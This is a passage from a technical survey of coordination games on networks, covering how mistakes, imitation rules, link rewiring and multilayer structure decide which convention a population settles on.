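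Full agreement is harder to leave. A lone B-player among A-players earns 0, sees neighbours who earn 1 and switches back. B-players can last only if at least two are adjacent, so a neighbour of the first must also err before the first switches back. Because one mistake can end disagreement but breaking agreement takes two, the share of time spent in disagreement goes to zero as ε does. By symmetry, both conventions are stochastically stable.

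However, mistakes must be much rarer than 1% before the limiting result describes even a ring of 100 agents. At a rate of 1%, a new pair of dissenters appears about once every 50 units of time, while a border typically drifts only two or three places in 100 units, so the ring would seldom be in full agreement.

### Counting mistakes among 100 agents

Suppose 100 agents on a complete graph play the stag hunt with S = −0.5 and T = 0.7, updating one at a time by best response. An agent gets a higher payoff from A if more than 62.5% of its partners play A, which means at least 62 of the other 99.

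If everyone plays A and 38 agents switch to B by mistake, 62 A-players remain. If one of them reconsiders first, it sees only 61 others on A and chooses B, and everyone else then follows. Leaving B is harder. If everyone plays B, it takes 62 mistakes to reach the same tipping point, from which A takes over if a B-player reconsiders first.

One can calculate the exact effect on the long-run shares. Let p(n) be the share of time with n A-players. In the long run, the population moves from n to n + 1 as often as it moves back. Below the tipping point, the upward move requires one of the 100 − n B-players to err, and the downward move requires one of n + 1 A-players to follow best response. So

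p(n + 1)/p(n) = (100 − n)/(n + 1) × ε/(1 − ε) for n up to 61,

and from 62 on the last factor is (1 − ε)/ε. Multiplying all 100 ratios cancels the first fractions and leaves

p(100)/p(0) = (ε/(1 − ε))^(62 − 38) = (ε/(1 − ε))^24.

With a 10% mistake rate, the population spends about 10^23 times as long in full agreement on B as on A. As the mistake rate ε goes to zero, this ratio grows without limit, and all-B is the only stochastically stable state.

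*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) introduced this kind of analysis for a finite population with continuing mistakes. Weidenholzer points out that its original rule is a form of imitation, in which agents switch to the action that currently earns more on average. Under that rule, it takes 37 mistakes to move the population in this example from A to B and 64 to move it back, so B still wins. In general, the risk-dominant convention wins in a large enough population because fewer than half the agents need to err to bring it about.

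Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 with different assumptions. In Young's model, as Weidenholzer describes it, one player is drawn for each role, such as buyer and seller. Each sees a random sample of recent plays and chooses a best response to it, apart from occasional mistakes.

### Why large populations wait so long

The number of mistakes needed on a complete graph grows in proportion to the population. The table shows roughly how long a population takes to tip from all A to B in the same stag hunt when agents err 10% of the time. Each agent reconsiders once per unit of time on average.

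| Agents | Mistakes needed | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 800 units |
| 50 | 19 | 1 million units |
| 100 | 38 | 700 billion units |

With a mistake rate of 1%, the wait for 100 agents is about 10^47 units of time. Mistakes must accumulate faster than agents correct them, though they need not all happen at once.

Mailath and colleagues recognised this difficulty. According to Weidenholzer, their example was the QWERTY keyboard, which has so many users that independent errors would not replace it within any reasonable time.

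### Ellison's ring

In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) found that history largely determines what a large population does over a finite period if agents can be matched with anyone, but that mistakes may determine the outcome if agents play only a few neighbours.

Suppose agents on a ring play their r nearest neighbours on each side, use best response, and all start with A. If r agents in a row switch to B by mistake, the A-player at each end of the row has half its partners playing B, which is enough for B to spread around the ring if B is risk-dominant. The expected wait for B to take over is of order ε^(−r), whatever the population size.

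The reverse change is much harder. Any r + 1 adjacent B-players keep playing B, because each has r partners who also play B, and B then spreads from them. Leaving B permanently therefore takes at least one mistake in every stretch of r + 1 agents, or about N/(r + 1) mistakes in total. B is the only stochastically stable convention if N exceeds (r + 1)².

The difference in speed is enormous. With 100 agents, S = −0.5, T = 0.7 and a mistake rate of 1%, the approximate waits before B starts to spread are:

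| Network | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| Ring, two neighbours each | 1.5 units |
| Ring, four neighbours each | 35 units |
| Complete graph | 10^47 units |

When each agent has two neighbours, one mistake occurs somewhere on the ring per unit of time. It succeeds with probability 2/3, since either neighbour may move before the agent corrects itself. The block of B-players then grows by about two agents per unit of time. B doesn't take longer to start on a larger ring, because there are more places where it can start.

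### Stepping stones on a grid

In this stag hunt on the four-neighbour grid, B cannot spread from a small group by best response alone, but a 2 by 2 block of B-players survives. The population can therefore change in stages.

Two mistakes at diagonally opposite corners are enough to create such a block, because the other two agents then each have two B-playing neighbours and can switch. If an agent just outside one side later makes a mistake, the rest of the row along that side can switch too. Each further step also takes a single mistake, and the block can stay frozen until that mistake happens, however long it takes.

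Weidenholzer presents Ellison's later proof that this makes the risk-dominant convention the long-run outcome on a grid that wraps around at the edges. The wait to reach it is of order ε^(−2), even in a large population. Leaving the convention takes at least 100 mistakes on a 100 by 100 grid, because B can recover as long as one complete row and one complete column still play it.

Few links per agent do not make change fast unless those links are local. A random regular graph with eight links per agent, for example, lacks these stepping stones. In the same stag hunt, a B-player needs at least three B-playing neighbours to keep its action, and, as noted earlier, large random networks almost never contain small groups in which every member has three links to other members. Mistakes therefore disappear unless they involve a substantial part of the population, so the number of mistakes needed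 for change grows with population size.

### Other assumptions about mistakes

All these counts assume that mistakes are equally likely everywhere. Weidenholzer credits Bergin and Lipman with the objection that agents err more often when they are dissatisfied. Suppose A-players err with probability ε² and B-players with probability ε. Each of the 38 mistakes needed to move from A to B then counts twice, for a total of 76, which exceeds the 62 needed to move back. A, the payoff-dominant convention, therefore becomes the long-run outcome, although neither the game nor the network has changed.

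This objection doesn't hold on a large enough ring. Doubling the weight of the r mistakes that start B gives 2r, which doesn't depend on population size, whereas the number of mistakes needed to remove B grows with the ring. Weidenholzer credits this answer to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi.

Adding a third action that is always worse than the other two can also reverse the result on a complete graph. If one person choosing this action makes A the best response for everyone else, a single mistake is enough to move the population from B to A. On a large enough ring, the effect of the mistake stays local and B can spread back.

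### Copying the best-paid agent when partners change

Robson and Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that imitation can favour the better convention if agents do not play everyone. In the version Weidenholzer presents, agents form new random pairs each round and play only their current partner. An agent who reconsiders copies whoever earned most in the whole population, and every agent has the same small probability of making a mistake.

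Suppose all 100 agents play B and two switch to A by mistake. They have a 1 in 99 chance of meeting in a given round. If they do, each earns 1, the highest payoff the game allows, and everyone who reconsiders copies them. Two mistakes are therefore enough to move a population of any size from B to A.

The population can leave all-A only if no two A-players meet, since a single such pair would again earn the highest payoff. This requires at least 50 of the 100 agents to play B. All-A is therefore the only stochastically stable state, and the theorem holds for every even population of at least six.

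The decisive step depends on random pairing. On a complete graph, the same two A-players would each play the other once and B-players 98 times. With S = −0.5, each would earn 1 − 49 = −48, compared with 1.4 for each B-player, and nobody would copy them. Under random pairing, two A-players can be matched with each other and earn the highest payoff, and because players copy the highest payoff, one such match is enough for A to spread.

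### Seeing beyond one's partners

In *Contagion and efficiency*, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer kept each agent's partners fixed but let agents observe others besides their partners. Agents copy whoever has the highest payoff among those they observe, and they make mistakes with the same small probability in every state.

As shown earlier, on a ring where each agent plays r neighbours on either side, A then spreads for any r once 2r + 1 adjacent agents play it. The middle agent has only A-players as partners and earns the maximum, and the B-players just outside the group can see that agent. Leaving B therefore takes at most 2r + 1 mistakes.

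Removing A takes at least N/(2r + 1) mistakes, because they must break up every group of 2r + 1 A-players. The payoff-dominant convention therefore prevails if N exceeds (2r + 1)². With 100 agents who have four partners each, five mistakes are enough to establish A, but removing it takes at least 20.

This result does not require a minimum number of partners, unlike their 2006 theorem, which assumes that agents see only those they play. It also extends beyond rings. According to Weidenholzer, A wins on any network where agents also see others they don't play, provided that there are more non-overlapping neighbourhoods than agents in the smallest neighbourhood. A complete graph fails this condition because all its neighbourhoods overlap.

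### Playing with anyone but watching only a few

In Khan's (2013) *Coordination under global random interaction and local imitation*, each agent plays one partner drawn at random from the whole population but sees only the payoffs of its neighbours on a connected network. All agents revise their choices at the same time, copying the agent they see with the highest payoff, and occasionally make mistakes.

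Two A-players who happen to meet still earn the highest payoff. Their neighbours copy them, and A spreads to everyone if later pairings are favourable. Khan proved that all-A is always stochastically stable, but that all-B can be too, because agents may not see the A-players who are doing well.

On a chain, two mistakes can also lead to B. Suppose agents 1 and 2, at one end, play B by mistake while everyone else plays A, and these two happen to meet agents 3 and 4. In the stag hunt with S = −0.5 and T = 0.7, agents 1 and 2 earn 0.7 each, while agents 3 and 4 earn −0.5 each. Agent 3 sees only agents 2 and 4, not the pairs of A-players elsewhere who earn 1 each, so it copies B. If two B-players then meet agents 4 and 5, agent 4 switches as well, and B can spread to the other end.

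On a ring, the two B-players would have an A-player on each side. They can lower the payoffs of two A-players on one side, but the A-player on the other side may then earn 1 and lead the B-player next to it to switch back to A. Khan proved more generally that all-A is the only stochastically stable state if everyone sees the same number of others, or if everyone sees at least four others.

The table compares the assumptions and the number of mistakes for 100 agents in this stag hunt. In every case, mistakes are equally likely in all states.

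| Model | Partners | Information used | Mistakes from A to B | Mistakes from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, best response | Everyone | Everyone's action | 38 | 62 |
| Ellison, r = 2 | Four nearest | Their actions | At most 2 | At least 33 |
| Robson and Vega-Redondo | One at random | Everyone's payoff | 50 | 2 |
| Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, r = 2 | Four nearest | Payoffs of six or more nearest | At least 20 | At most 5 |
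| Khan, on a chain | One at random | Payoffs of adjacent agents | 2 | 2 |

### Finite time and the starting point

In the limit of rare mistakes, the starting state has no effect on the long-run shares. It still had an effect over 200,000 rounds in the ring simulations by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, where agents erred in 1% to 10% of decisions. Runs that started with a majority on A spent 74% of their time in full agreement on A rather than B, compared with 37% for runs that started with a majority on B.

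When they repeated the runs without mistakes, 55.1% of the starting states led to all-A, close to the average share of about 56% with mistakes. The outcome without mistakes strongly predicted the outcome with them, though individual runs did not necessarily end the same way.

The same simulations support the explanations above. Agents played all their neighbours each round in some runs and only a random selection of them in others. The table gives the average share of full agreements that were on A.

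| Agents play | They see further than they play | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| All neighbours | 63.9% | 26.4% |
| A random selection | 85.5% | 51.7% |

The share was 99.2% when agents saw further than they played and the population exceeded (2r + 1)², as the theorem requires. The theorem is therefore a good guide when its conditions hold, even when mistakes are not especially rare.

Khan, Peeters and colleagues (2015), in *Network Characteristics Enabling Efficient Coordination*, simulated Khan's model without mistakes on networks of 100 to 300 agents with a mean degree of about 4, 6 or 8. The initial share of A-players had the most influence on whether everyone ended up on A. The arrangement of links mattered only within a narrow range of starting shares, where networks with a few very well-connected agents reached A more often than rings with some links rewired at random.

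### When costly mistakes are rarer

People may be less likely to make a mistake if it costs them more. Under the logit rule, which Lawrence Blume applied to such games in 1993, an agent chooses A with probability

e^(βu_A)/(e^(βu_A) + e^(βu_B)),

where u_A and u_B are the payoffs it would earn from A and B. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows the rule approaches best response. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) credits Blume with showing that the risk-dominant convention prevails in the long run.

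The general game has a potential function that explains why. Each link between two A-players has value 1 − T, each link between two B-players has value −S, and each active link has value 0. The potential, Φ, is the sum of these values, and any agent's gain from switching equals the resulting change in Φ. If agents move one at a time, the long-run probability of a state is proportional to e^(βΦ). With S = −0.5 and T = 0.7, a link is worth 0.3 if both agents play A and 0.5 if both play B, so all-B has the highest potential on every connected network. The arrangement of links cannot change which convention prevails as β grows, but it can change how long the agents take to reach it.

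To get from all-A to all-B, the population must pass through states with a lower Φ. With 100 agents on a complete graph, Φ falls from 1,485 to about 919, a drop of 566. On a ring where each agent has four neighbours, the drop is 1.6. Dividing each drop by the number of partners per agent, which makes payoffs comparable, gives 5.7 for the complete graph and 0.4 for the ring. With 1,000 agents, these figures become 56 and 0.4. The wait for the switch grows roughly exponentially with β times the drop, so the switch takes far longer on larger complete graphs.

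Montanari and Saberi (2008) derived the corresponding division for general networks in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*. The risk-dominant convention spreads slowly on highly connected, non-local networks and quickly on poorly connected, low-dimensional ones, such as rings and grids. More links thus help agents follow a small initial majority, but can prevent them from abandoning an established convention.

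The cutwidth is a similar measure for the pure game. It is the largest number of active links at any point as agents switch from A to B one at a time, in the order that keeps this peak as low as possible. The cutwidth is 2 for a ring of 100 agents with two neighbours each, 11 for a 10 by 10 grid without wrapped edges and 2,500 for a complete graph of 100. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* notes that earlier results on cutwidth can give upper limits on how long such a population takes to approach its long-run behaviour.

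Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, keep β fixed, so mistakes never become negligible. They prove that on regular networks the long-run probability of full agreement rises with the number of links per agent. In their model, an agent's payoff is the total from its interactions with all its neighbours, so an agent with more neighbours loses more payoff by making a mistake. In the stag hunt used here, at β = 1, an agent whose neighbours all play B chooses A with probability 12% if it has four neighbours, 1.8% if it has eight and 0.03% if it has sixteen.

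This is compatible with Montanari and Saberi's result. Extra links increase the share of time the population spends in agreement, but they can also greatly slow the move from one convention to the other. Wang and colleagues also find that in large populations with a given total number of links, agreement is most likely when every agent has the same number of links.

### Attitudes to risk

The calculations so far assume that agents compare average payoffs. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026), agents may instead give extra weight to good or bad outcomes. They value an uncertain payoff R at (1/γ) log E[e^(γR)], where E denotes the average. Agents seek risk when γ is positive, avoid it when γ is negative, and use the ordinary average when γ = 0.

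In the earlier stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, where agents meet random partners from the whole population, an agent prefers A only if the share playing A exceeds a threshold. This threshold falls as γ rises, from 88% at γ = −0.5 to two thirds at γ = 0 and about 2% at γ = 2. It equals one half at γ ≈ 0.28. Above this value of γ, it takes fewer mistakes to establish A than to remove it in a large population, so sufficiently risk-seeking agents settle on A, the better convention. Risk-averse agents settle on B, which has the higher worst-case payoff.

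When agents differ in their attitudes to risk, disagreement can be the long-run outcome. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, by Mohammadi and colleagues, considers a population in which 30% of agents are risk-seekers with γ = 2 and the other 70% have γ = −0.5. Suppose the risk-seekers play A and the others play B. Nobody wants to switch, because the 30% share playing A is above the threshold at which risk-seekers prefer A but below the threshold for the others.

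With 100 such agents, it takes three mistakes to move from all-B to this split and 13 to move to it from all-A. Moving from the split to all-B takes 28 mistakes, and moving to all-A takes 58. Rare mistakes remove disagreement only if it is easier to leave than agreement. Here it is harder, so the split is the only stochastically stable state, although its average payoff is 1.97, compared with 2 when everyone plays B and 4 when everyone plays A.

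### How long a frozen state can last

A single mistake can undo some frozen states. One example is the minority of about 50 imitators described earlier, who surround one very well-connected agent in a population of 1,000 playing the pure game. If the central agent errs and plays the majority's action, its neighbours no longer see anyone on their own side earning much. The first neighbour to reconsider copies a member of the majority and soon earns about 29, which gives the central agent a reason not to switch back. The group collapses unless the central agent reconsiders before any of its 48 neighbours. At a mistake rate of 1%, the central agent errs about once every 100 units of time.

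On a complete graph, a convention that everyone follows can last far longer, even if it is not stochastically stable. In the stag hunt with S = −0.5 and T = 0.7, 100 best responders who all play A will, in theory, eventually move to B and spend almost all their time there. But if each player reconsidered once a day and erred one time in ten, the move would take about 1.8 billion years on average.

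## Ways out of a frozen state: random copying, rewiring and second networks

Rare mistakes can free a frozen population, but they also keep disturbing one that has already agreed. Researchers have also studied models in which agents sometimes copy a neighbour at random, replace some of their partners, or belong to two networks at once.

### Adding random copying

In the model of Vilone and colleagues, agents play the pure game and reconsider one at a time. An agent uses the voter rule with probability q and unconditional imitation with probability 1 − q.

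Any positive q rules out frozen disagreement on a connected network, because either agent on an active link may copy the other. From every state, a series of such copies can carry one action to everybody, however unlikely that series is, so a finite population eventually agrees. After that nothing changes, because all neighbours have the same action. Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014), in *Social imitation versus strategic choice, or consensus versus cooperation*, call random copying interfacial noise, because it acts only where the two actions meet, whereas mistakes can also occur in the middle of a block.

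Agreement is certain in the end, but it can take a long time. On a chain, imitation never changes an agent at a border, while random copying makes it switch with probability q/2 per turn. Borders therefore wander and disappear when they meet, as they do when tied best responders sometimes switch. On a long chain, the share of active links falls to about 1/√(4πqt) after t units of time, so it reaches 1% after roughly 800/q units, or 8,000 if q is 0.1. Imitation only slows the process here, so pure random copying is fastest.

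On a grid with four neighbours per agent, random copying can also move the straight borders that freeze under imitation. If an A-player on such a border copies the B-player opposite, that B-player then earns 4, while the switching agent's highest-earning A-neighbour drops from 4 to 3. Imitation therefore does not reverse the switch. This fits the simulations mentioned earlier, in which any amount of random copying led chains and grids to agreement.

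### Sparse random networks

On random networks with few links per agent, imitation alone freezes in disagreement. Under the voter rule alone, agents keep changing their actions, but the share of links between agents with different actions stays roughly constant, and they reach agreement only by chance, after a time proportional to the population. Mixing the two rules produces agreement much faster than using either alone.

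Vilone and colleagues simulated it on Erdős–Rényi graphs with mean degrees of 9 and 14 and on scale-free networks with β = 3.5 and β = 2.5. In a scale-free network, the share of agents with k links falls as k^(−β), so a lower β gives more agents with very many links. On all four kinds of network, the time until fewer than 1% of links were active was shortest at an intermediate q, which differed between networks.

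At a mean degree of 9 and q = 0.7, the decline in active links looked much the same for all populations above a certain size. Vilone and colleagues conclude that the time to agreement does not grow with the population. Strictly, this applies only to the time taken to reach the 1% mark. Full agreement must take a little longer in larger populations, because about half the agents have to change their action and each needs a turn to do so. The last of these turns comes after about 7 units of time with 1,000 agents, as on a complete graph, and after about 14 with a million.

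When there is more random copying than the optimum, active links disappear exponentially, but the time needed grows as 1/(1 − q) as q approaches 1. (In simulations with 8,000 agents, the fitted exponent was 0.95 instead of 1.) When there is less, the share of active links falls only as a power of time, t^(−γ), and γ shrinks towards zero as q does. To halve the share of active links, the elapsed time must increase fourfold if γ is 0.5 and about a thousandfold if γ is 0.1.

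### Two rules in a population of cliques

Vilone and colleagues return to their population of fully connected groups, or cliques, to explain why the mixture works. Each agent has n links inside its clique and C links to other cliques, with α = C/n. The share of A-players is ρᵢ in clique i and ρ in the whole population.

An agent who copies at random picks an outsider with probability α/(1 + α). Under the voter rule, the share in each clique therefore drifts towards the population share:

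dρᵢ/dt = α/(1 + α) × (ρ − ρᵢ).

The cliques are at rest only if they all have the same share of A-players.

Under imitation, an A-player in clique i earns about nρᵢ + Cρ, and a B-player earns n(1 − ρᵢ) + C(1 − ρ). The A-players earn more if

ρᵢ − 1/2 + α(ρ − 1/2) > 0.

In that case the B-players in the clique switch to A, and otherwise the A-players switch to B. A clique stops changing only when all its members agree. The other rule requires every clique to have the same share of A-players, so both rules are satisfied only when the whole population plays one action. Vilone and colleagues conclude that the mixture must reach full agreement.

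The equations do not quite prove this, because the effects of the two rules on a clique can also cancel out. Let α be 1/4 and q be 1/2, and suppose that half the cliques favour A and half favour B. In a clique where 92% of members play A, random copying then lowers the share of A-players by about 4 percentage points per unit of time and imitation raises it by the same amount, so the share stays at 92%. With this α and q, such a balance is possible whatever proportion of cliques favour A. At q = 0.9 it is possible if between 30% and 70% of cliques favour A, and at q = 0.99 only if between 48% and 52% do.

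The equations leave out chance, which can end the balance. In a clique of nine, random copying will occasionally lead five members to adopt B, and the rest then follow by imitation. In a clique of a hundred, this would be extremely rare. Random copying should therefore be slow to end disagreement between large communities with few links to each other, such as those in the key-signing network. The random networks in the simulations have no such communities.

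Near q = 1, all cliques have nearly the same share of A-players, so imitation leads everyone towards the population's majority choice. The minority then shrinks as e^(−(1 − q)t), which explains the time of 1/(1 − q). Starting from an even split, only 1% of links would be active after about 46 time units at q = 0.9 and 460 at q = 0.99.

The mixture does not produce quick agreement in every game. Vilone and colleagues (2014) applied it to a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector earns 1.4 from a cooperator but almost nothing from another defector. On a random network with a mean degree of 5.14 and q = 0.5, the time to agreement grew exponentially with population size, by a factor of about 25 for every additional 1,000 agents according to their fitted curve. This is probably because defectors earn less as they become more numerous. In a coordination game, by contrast, an action that gets ahead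 by chance earns more, so imitation adds to its lead.

### Changing partners

González Casado and colleagues let agents replace neighbours who play a different action. At each step, a randomly chosen agent picks one of its neighbours at random. If the two play different actions, the agent cuts the link with probability p and forms a new one with a random member of the rest of the population, whatever that member plays. If it does not cut the link, it applies its copying rule. Under the replicator rule, it compares its payoff with that of the neighbour it picked, while under unconditional imitation it looks at the neighbour with the highest payoff, who may not be the one it picked.

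A state with active links can no longer freeze, because an agent eventually picks such a link and cuts it. A run ends when no active links remain, either because everyone agrees or because the network has split into separate groups with different conventions.

In the simplest case, the replicator rule with p = 1, agents always cut the link instead of copying a different action. With 1,000 agents and a mean degree of 30, about 7,500 of the 15,000 links are active at the start. Half of new links join agents who agree, so it takes about 15,000 cuts to remove every active link. The population ends up split into two groups, the agents who started with A and those who started with B.

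González Casado and colleagues ran the pure game 3,000 times for each value of p on Erdős–Rényi graphs of this size and density.

| p | Replicator rule | Unconditional imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Agreement | Agreement in most runs, two groups in the rest |
| About 0.75 to 0.8 | Agreement or two groups | One large group and up to about 20 fragments of one or two agents |
| About 0.9 | Two groups | A second large group begins to form |
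| 1 | Two groups of equal size | Two groups of similar size |

The change is fairly sharp under the replicator rule, where outcomes vary most at p = 0.76, but gradual under imitation. With mean degrees of 10 and 20, the network splits at lower values of p because there are fewer links to cut. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of related models, reports a similar effect of density in another model with changing links.

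Rewiring does little to help imitators agree. In the supplement by González Casado and colleagues, at a mean degree of 30, 79% of runs ended in full agreement without rewiring and 82% did at p = 0.11. With rewiring, most of the runs that would have frozen end in a split instead.

In a population of 1,000 with a minority of 50, a majority member who cuts a link to the minority almost always reconnects to another majority member, so the link is no longer active. A minority member who cuts a link to the majority also reconnects to a majority member about 95% of the time, which leaves the link active. Most active links therefore disappear because majority members rewire them, and the minority probably ends up with far fewer links. Its members no longer mismatch anyone, but they still earn much less than they would in the majority.

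### Rewiring and the better convention

In the general game, rewiring can lead a whole population to the payoff-dominant convention even if the other one is safer. Suppose that after some rewiring, a share s of each agent's partners play the same action as the agent. Per partner, an A-player earns s + (1 − s)S and a B-player earns (1 − s)T, so A earns more if

T − S < s/(1 − s).

Without sorting, s is 1/2 in an evenly split population, and the condition reduces to the usual one that A is risk-dominant. As agents cut links to those who play differently, s rises and the condition becomes easier to meet. The table compares the required s with results for the replicator rule.

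| S | T | A earns more if s exceeds | Simulated outcome as p rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 50% | Either convention, with a tilt towards A, then a split |
| −1.35 | 0 | 57% | B, then A, then a split |
| −2.5 | −0.5 | 67% | B, then a split |

In the middle row, B is risk-dominant and wins when rewiring is rare. At intermediate p, every run ends with everyone playing A. B-players in this game earn nothing from anyone, so A-players do better than them with just enough A-playing partners to earn more than zero.

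In the last row, sorting would have to go further, but the network splits first. González Casado and colleagues also looked for this limit at T = 0.5 and found that A could take over the whole population only if S was above −1.5. At that value, the formula again requires two thirds. The estimate ignores differences in the number of links but suggests A can win if it becomes profitable before the groups separate.

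Once the network splits, part of the population can keep A where B would otherwise have won. The split can also preserve a poor convention. At S = T = −1.5, A is better and safer, but at high p the smaller group settles on B.

Even without rewiring, imitators reach A for some payoffs that make B risk-dominant, and rewiring widens the range of payoffs for which they do. All these simulations used Erdős–Rényi graphs, and González Casado and colleagues warn that other kinds of network may behave differently.

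### When links adjust faster than actions

Fast changes in links need not split a population. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, study a prisoner's dilemma in which agents can choose any level of cooperation from 0 to 1. Agents move gradually towards the levels of those they deal with, and more strongly towards those who earn more. Links vary in strength instead of being present or absent, and they adjust so quickly that a link's strength always equals the average cooperation level of the two agents it connects.

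Russell and colleagues prove that in a very large population without random disturbances, everyone converges to the same level of cooperation. Two features of the model seem to prevent a lasting split. Full cooperators and full defectors stay connected by links of strength 1/2, and they can settle on an intermediate level of cooperation, whereas drivers choosing a side of the road have no intermediate option. The theorem therefore does not contradict the splits found by González Casado and colleagues, and it does not apply to a choice between two conventions.

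The adjusting links affect the population's final level of cooperation. Suppose a share w starts as full cooperators, the rest start as full defectors, and earnings play no part in whom agents follow. The final level is then √(w(1 + w)/2). If w is one half, this is 0.61, compared with 0.5 on a complete network with equal links. The level is higher because cooperators have stronger links, which give them more influence.

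Let b be the benefit a full cooperator gives each partner and c the cost of giving it. When agents respond to earnings, average cooperation cannot fall if b is at least 3c and the starting share of cooperators is between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). With b = 5c, this range is one quarter to three quarters. If the share is strictly inside the range, the final level approaches full cooperation as agents respond more and more strongly to earnings.

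Agents in this model only move towards one another, so they cannot agree on a level outside the range they started with. Random disturbances remove this limit, and in some of the simulations the population then drifted towards more cooperation, but agents no longer settle on exactly one level.

### Learning from one group and playing with another

People sometimes interact with one group and learn from another, as when parents deal with their children but learn from other parents. *Learning and coordinating in a multilayer network* (Lugo and San Miguel, 2014) models this with two populations of 1,000 agents each. Agents play only with members of the other population and learn only from members of their own, and all agents update at the same time.

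Under their rule, an agent considers others' actions as well as its own earnings. It doubts its action if more than a share θ of those it learns from play the other action. It is dissatisfied with its payoff unless it earns the most its partners could give it, which in the pure game means matching all of them.

| | Highest possible payoff | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt | Keeps its action | Copies the best-paid agent it learns from, if that agent earns more |
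| Doubt | Copies the best-paid agent it learns from, if that agent earns more | Switches to the other action |

The bottom right cell helps prevent freezing, because an agent in that position switches even if it sees nobody who earns more. The results therefore do not show what effect two networks would have under unconditional imitation alone.

In the pure game, the populations never agree if θ is below one half. Nearly everyone starts out in doubt and underpaid, so nearly everyone switches at once, which leaves the shares close to one half. If θ is above one half, the agents within each population always agree. On random networks with a mean degree of 10, the two populations also agreed with each other in all 500 runs, but on complete networks they did so in only about half. In the other runs, one population played A and the other B, so every agent earned zero. That state is frozen because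 no agent can see a different action in its own population.

The figure of one half follows from the first round. On complete networks, all members of a population have the same partners, so the action that is more common in one population earns more in the other. If both populations start with a small majority for the same action, both move to that action. If their majorities favour different actions, each population moves to the other's majority action, and they end up disagreeing. Each case has a probability of one half. On random networks, agents have different partners and do not all move in one round, which probably gives the populations time to respond to each other.

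For the general game, Lugo and San Miguel use a version of the earlier game with T = −1 and S = −b − 1, in which B is risk-dominant when b is above 1. With b = 1.1, the two populations on complete networks agreed in almost 70% of runs. The first-round argument gives a similar figure. A now earns an agent more than B only if more than 51.2% of its partners choose A, and a random start gives each population such a share with a probability of 22%. Both populations then choose A with probability 0.22² and B with probability 0.78², so they agree with a probability of about 66%.

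On random networks with a mean degree of 10, A won for every b from 0.5 to 2, even though B was risk-dominant over most of that range. With mean degrees of 100 and 500, A lost ground at lower values of b. Lugo and San Miguel attribute A's success to local connections and agents' scepticism about what most others do. The rule itself also favours A, because B-players are never satisfied with their payoff. Even a B-player who matches all its partners earns half of what it could earn if everyone played A. The rule therefore requires agents to know that a better convention exists, whereas plain imitation does not.

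*Chimera and anticoordination states in learning dynamics* (2018) continues this line of work with two populations. The populations can settle on opposite actions, a state called anticoordination, so separating the neighbours an agent plays with from those it copies can itself create lasting disagreement.

### Playing different games on two networks

A person may also use one convention in two settings that favour different choices, such as work and home. *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks* (Raducha and San Miguel, 2022) models the settings as two layers, each a network with its own general coordination game. Action A is payoff-dominant on both layers, but A is risk-dominant on layer 1 and action B is risk-dominant on layer 2, by equal margins. A share of the agents, called the overlap, belongs to both layers and must play the same action on each.

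At each step, a randomly chosen agent on a randomly chosen layer reconsiders its action based only on that layer's game. For the replicator rule and best response, each layer is a random regular graph of 1,000 agents with eight links each. For imitation, each layer is a complete graph of 500 agents. The gap between the games is the difference between their values of S. In one set of simulations, both games are stag hunts with T = −S. For example, a gap of 0.6 gives S = −0.2 on layer 1 and −0.8 on layer 2.

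Without overlap, each layer reaches consensus on its own risk-dominant action. With enough overlap, both settle on the same state. Under best response, this requires an overlap of at least 0.5, and close to 1 for larger gaps. The two layers then end up on A or B equally often. Under the replicator rule, an overlap of about 0.2 can be enough if the gap is small.

Under best response, a small overlap prevents the full agreement that each layer would have reached by itself. Agents who belong to only one layer play its preferred action, while the shared agents are split about evenly. With an overlap of 0.4, 80% of layer 1 and 20% of layer 2 play A.

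Even with full overlap, best responders remain evenly split if the gap is more than half its maximum. This happens because each agent has eight links. The table shows how many A-playing neighbours an agent needs on each layer to choose A in the stag hunts. The last column gives the estimated rise in the probability of choosing A when the population's share of A-players rises from 50% to 51%.

| Gap | Needed on layer 1 | Needed on layer 2 | Rise in percentage points |
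|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 4 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 |

A small lead grows if the last number in a row is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the last two rows, an agent with a typical mix of neighbours chooses A when it reconsiders on layer 1 and B when it reconsiders on layer 2, so its neighbours hardly influence it. In the simulations, agreement fails at a gap of 0.5, which matches the prediction in the table.

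Under the replicator rule and imitation, the two layers tend to favour A over B. For many gaps, both layers always settle on A within a range of overlaps. With more overlap they sometimes settle on B, though A usually remains more common. Raducha and San Miguel call this preference surprising because the games favour A and B by equal margins.

In the simulations, when a shared agent reconsiders on one layer, its latest payoff is carried over to the other layer along with its action, which may explain much of A's advantage. Suppose 500 imitators on layer 1 have agreed on A and earn 499 each, while those on layer 2 have agreed on B and earn 0. A shared agent who last played on layer 1 then appears on layer 2 as an A-player with a payoff of 499, and the B-players there copy it. B cannot spread to layer 1 in the same way, because agents who agree on B earn nothing. This would explain why almost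 any overlap is enough for imitators to bring the layers together, and why best response, which doesn't depend on what others earn, doesn't favour A. If agents compared only payoffs from the same layer, A's advantage might be smaller.

The imitators in these simulations were on complete graphs, where a single layer already reaches agreement unless it is exactly tied. The results therefore do not show whether a second layer would free imitators frozen on a sparse network.

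## Laboratory groups playing coordination games on networks

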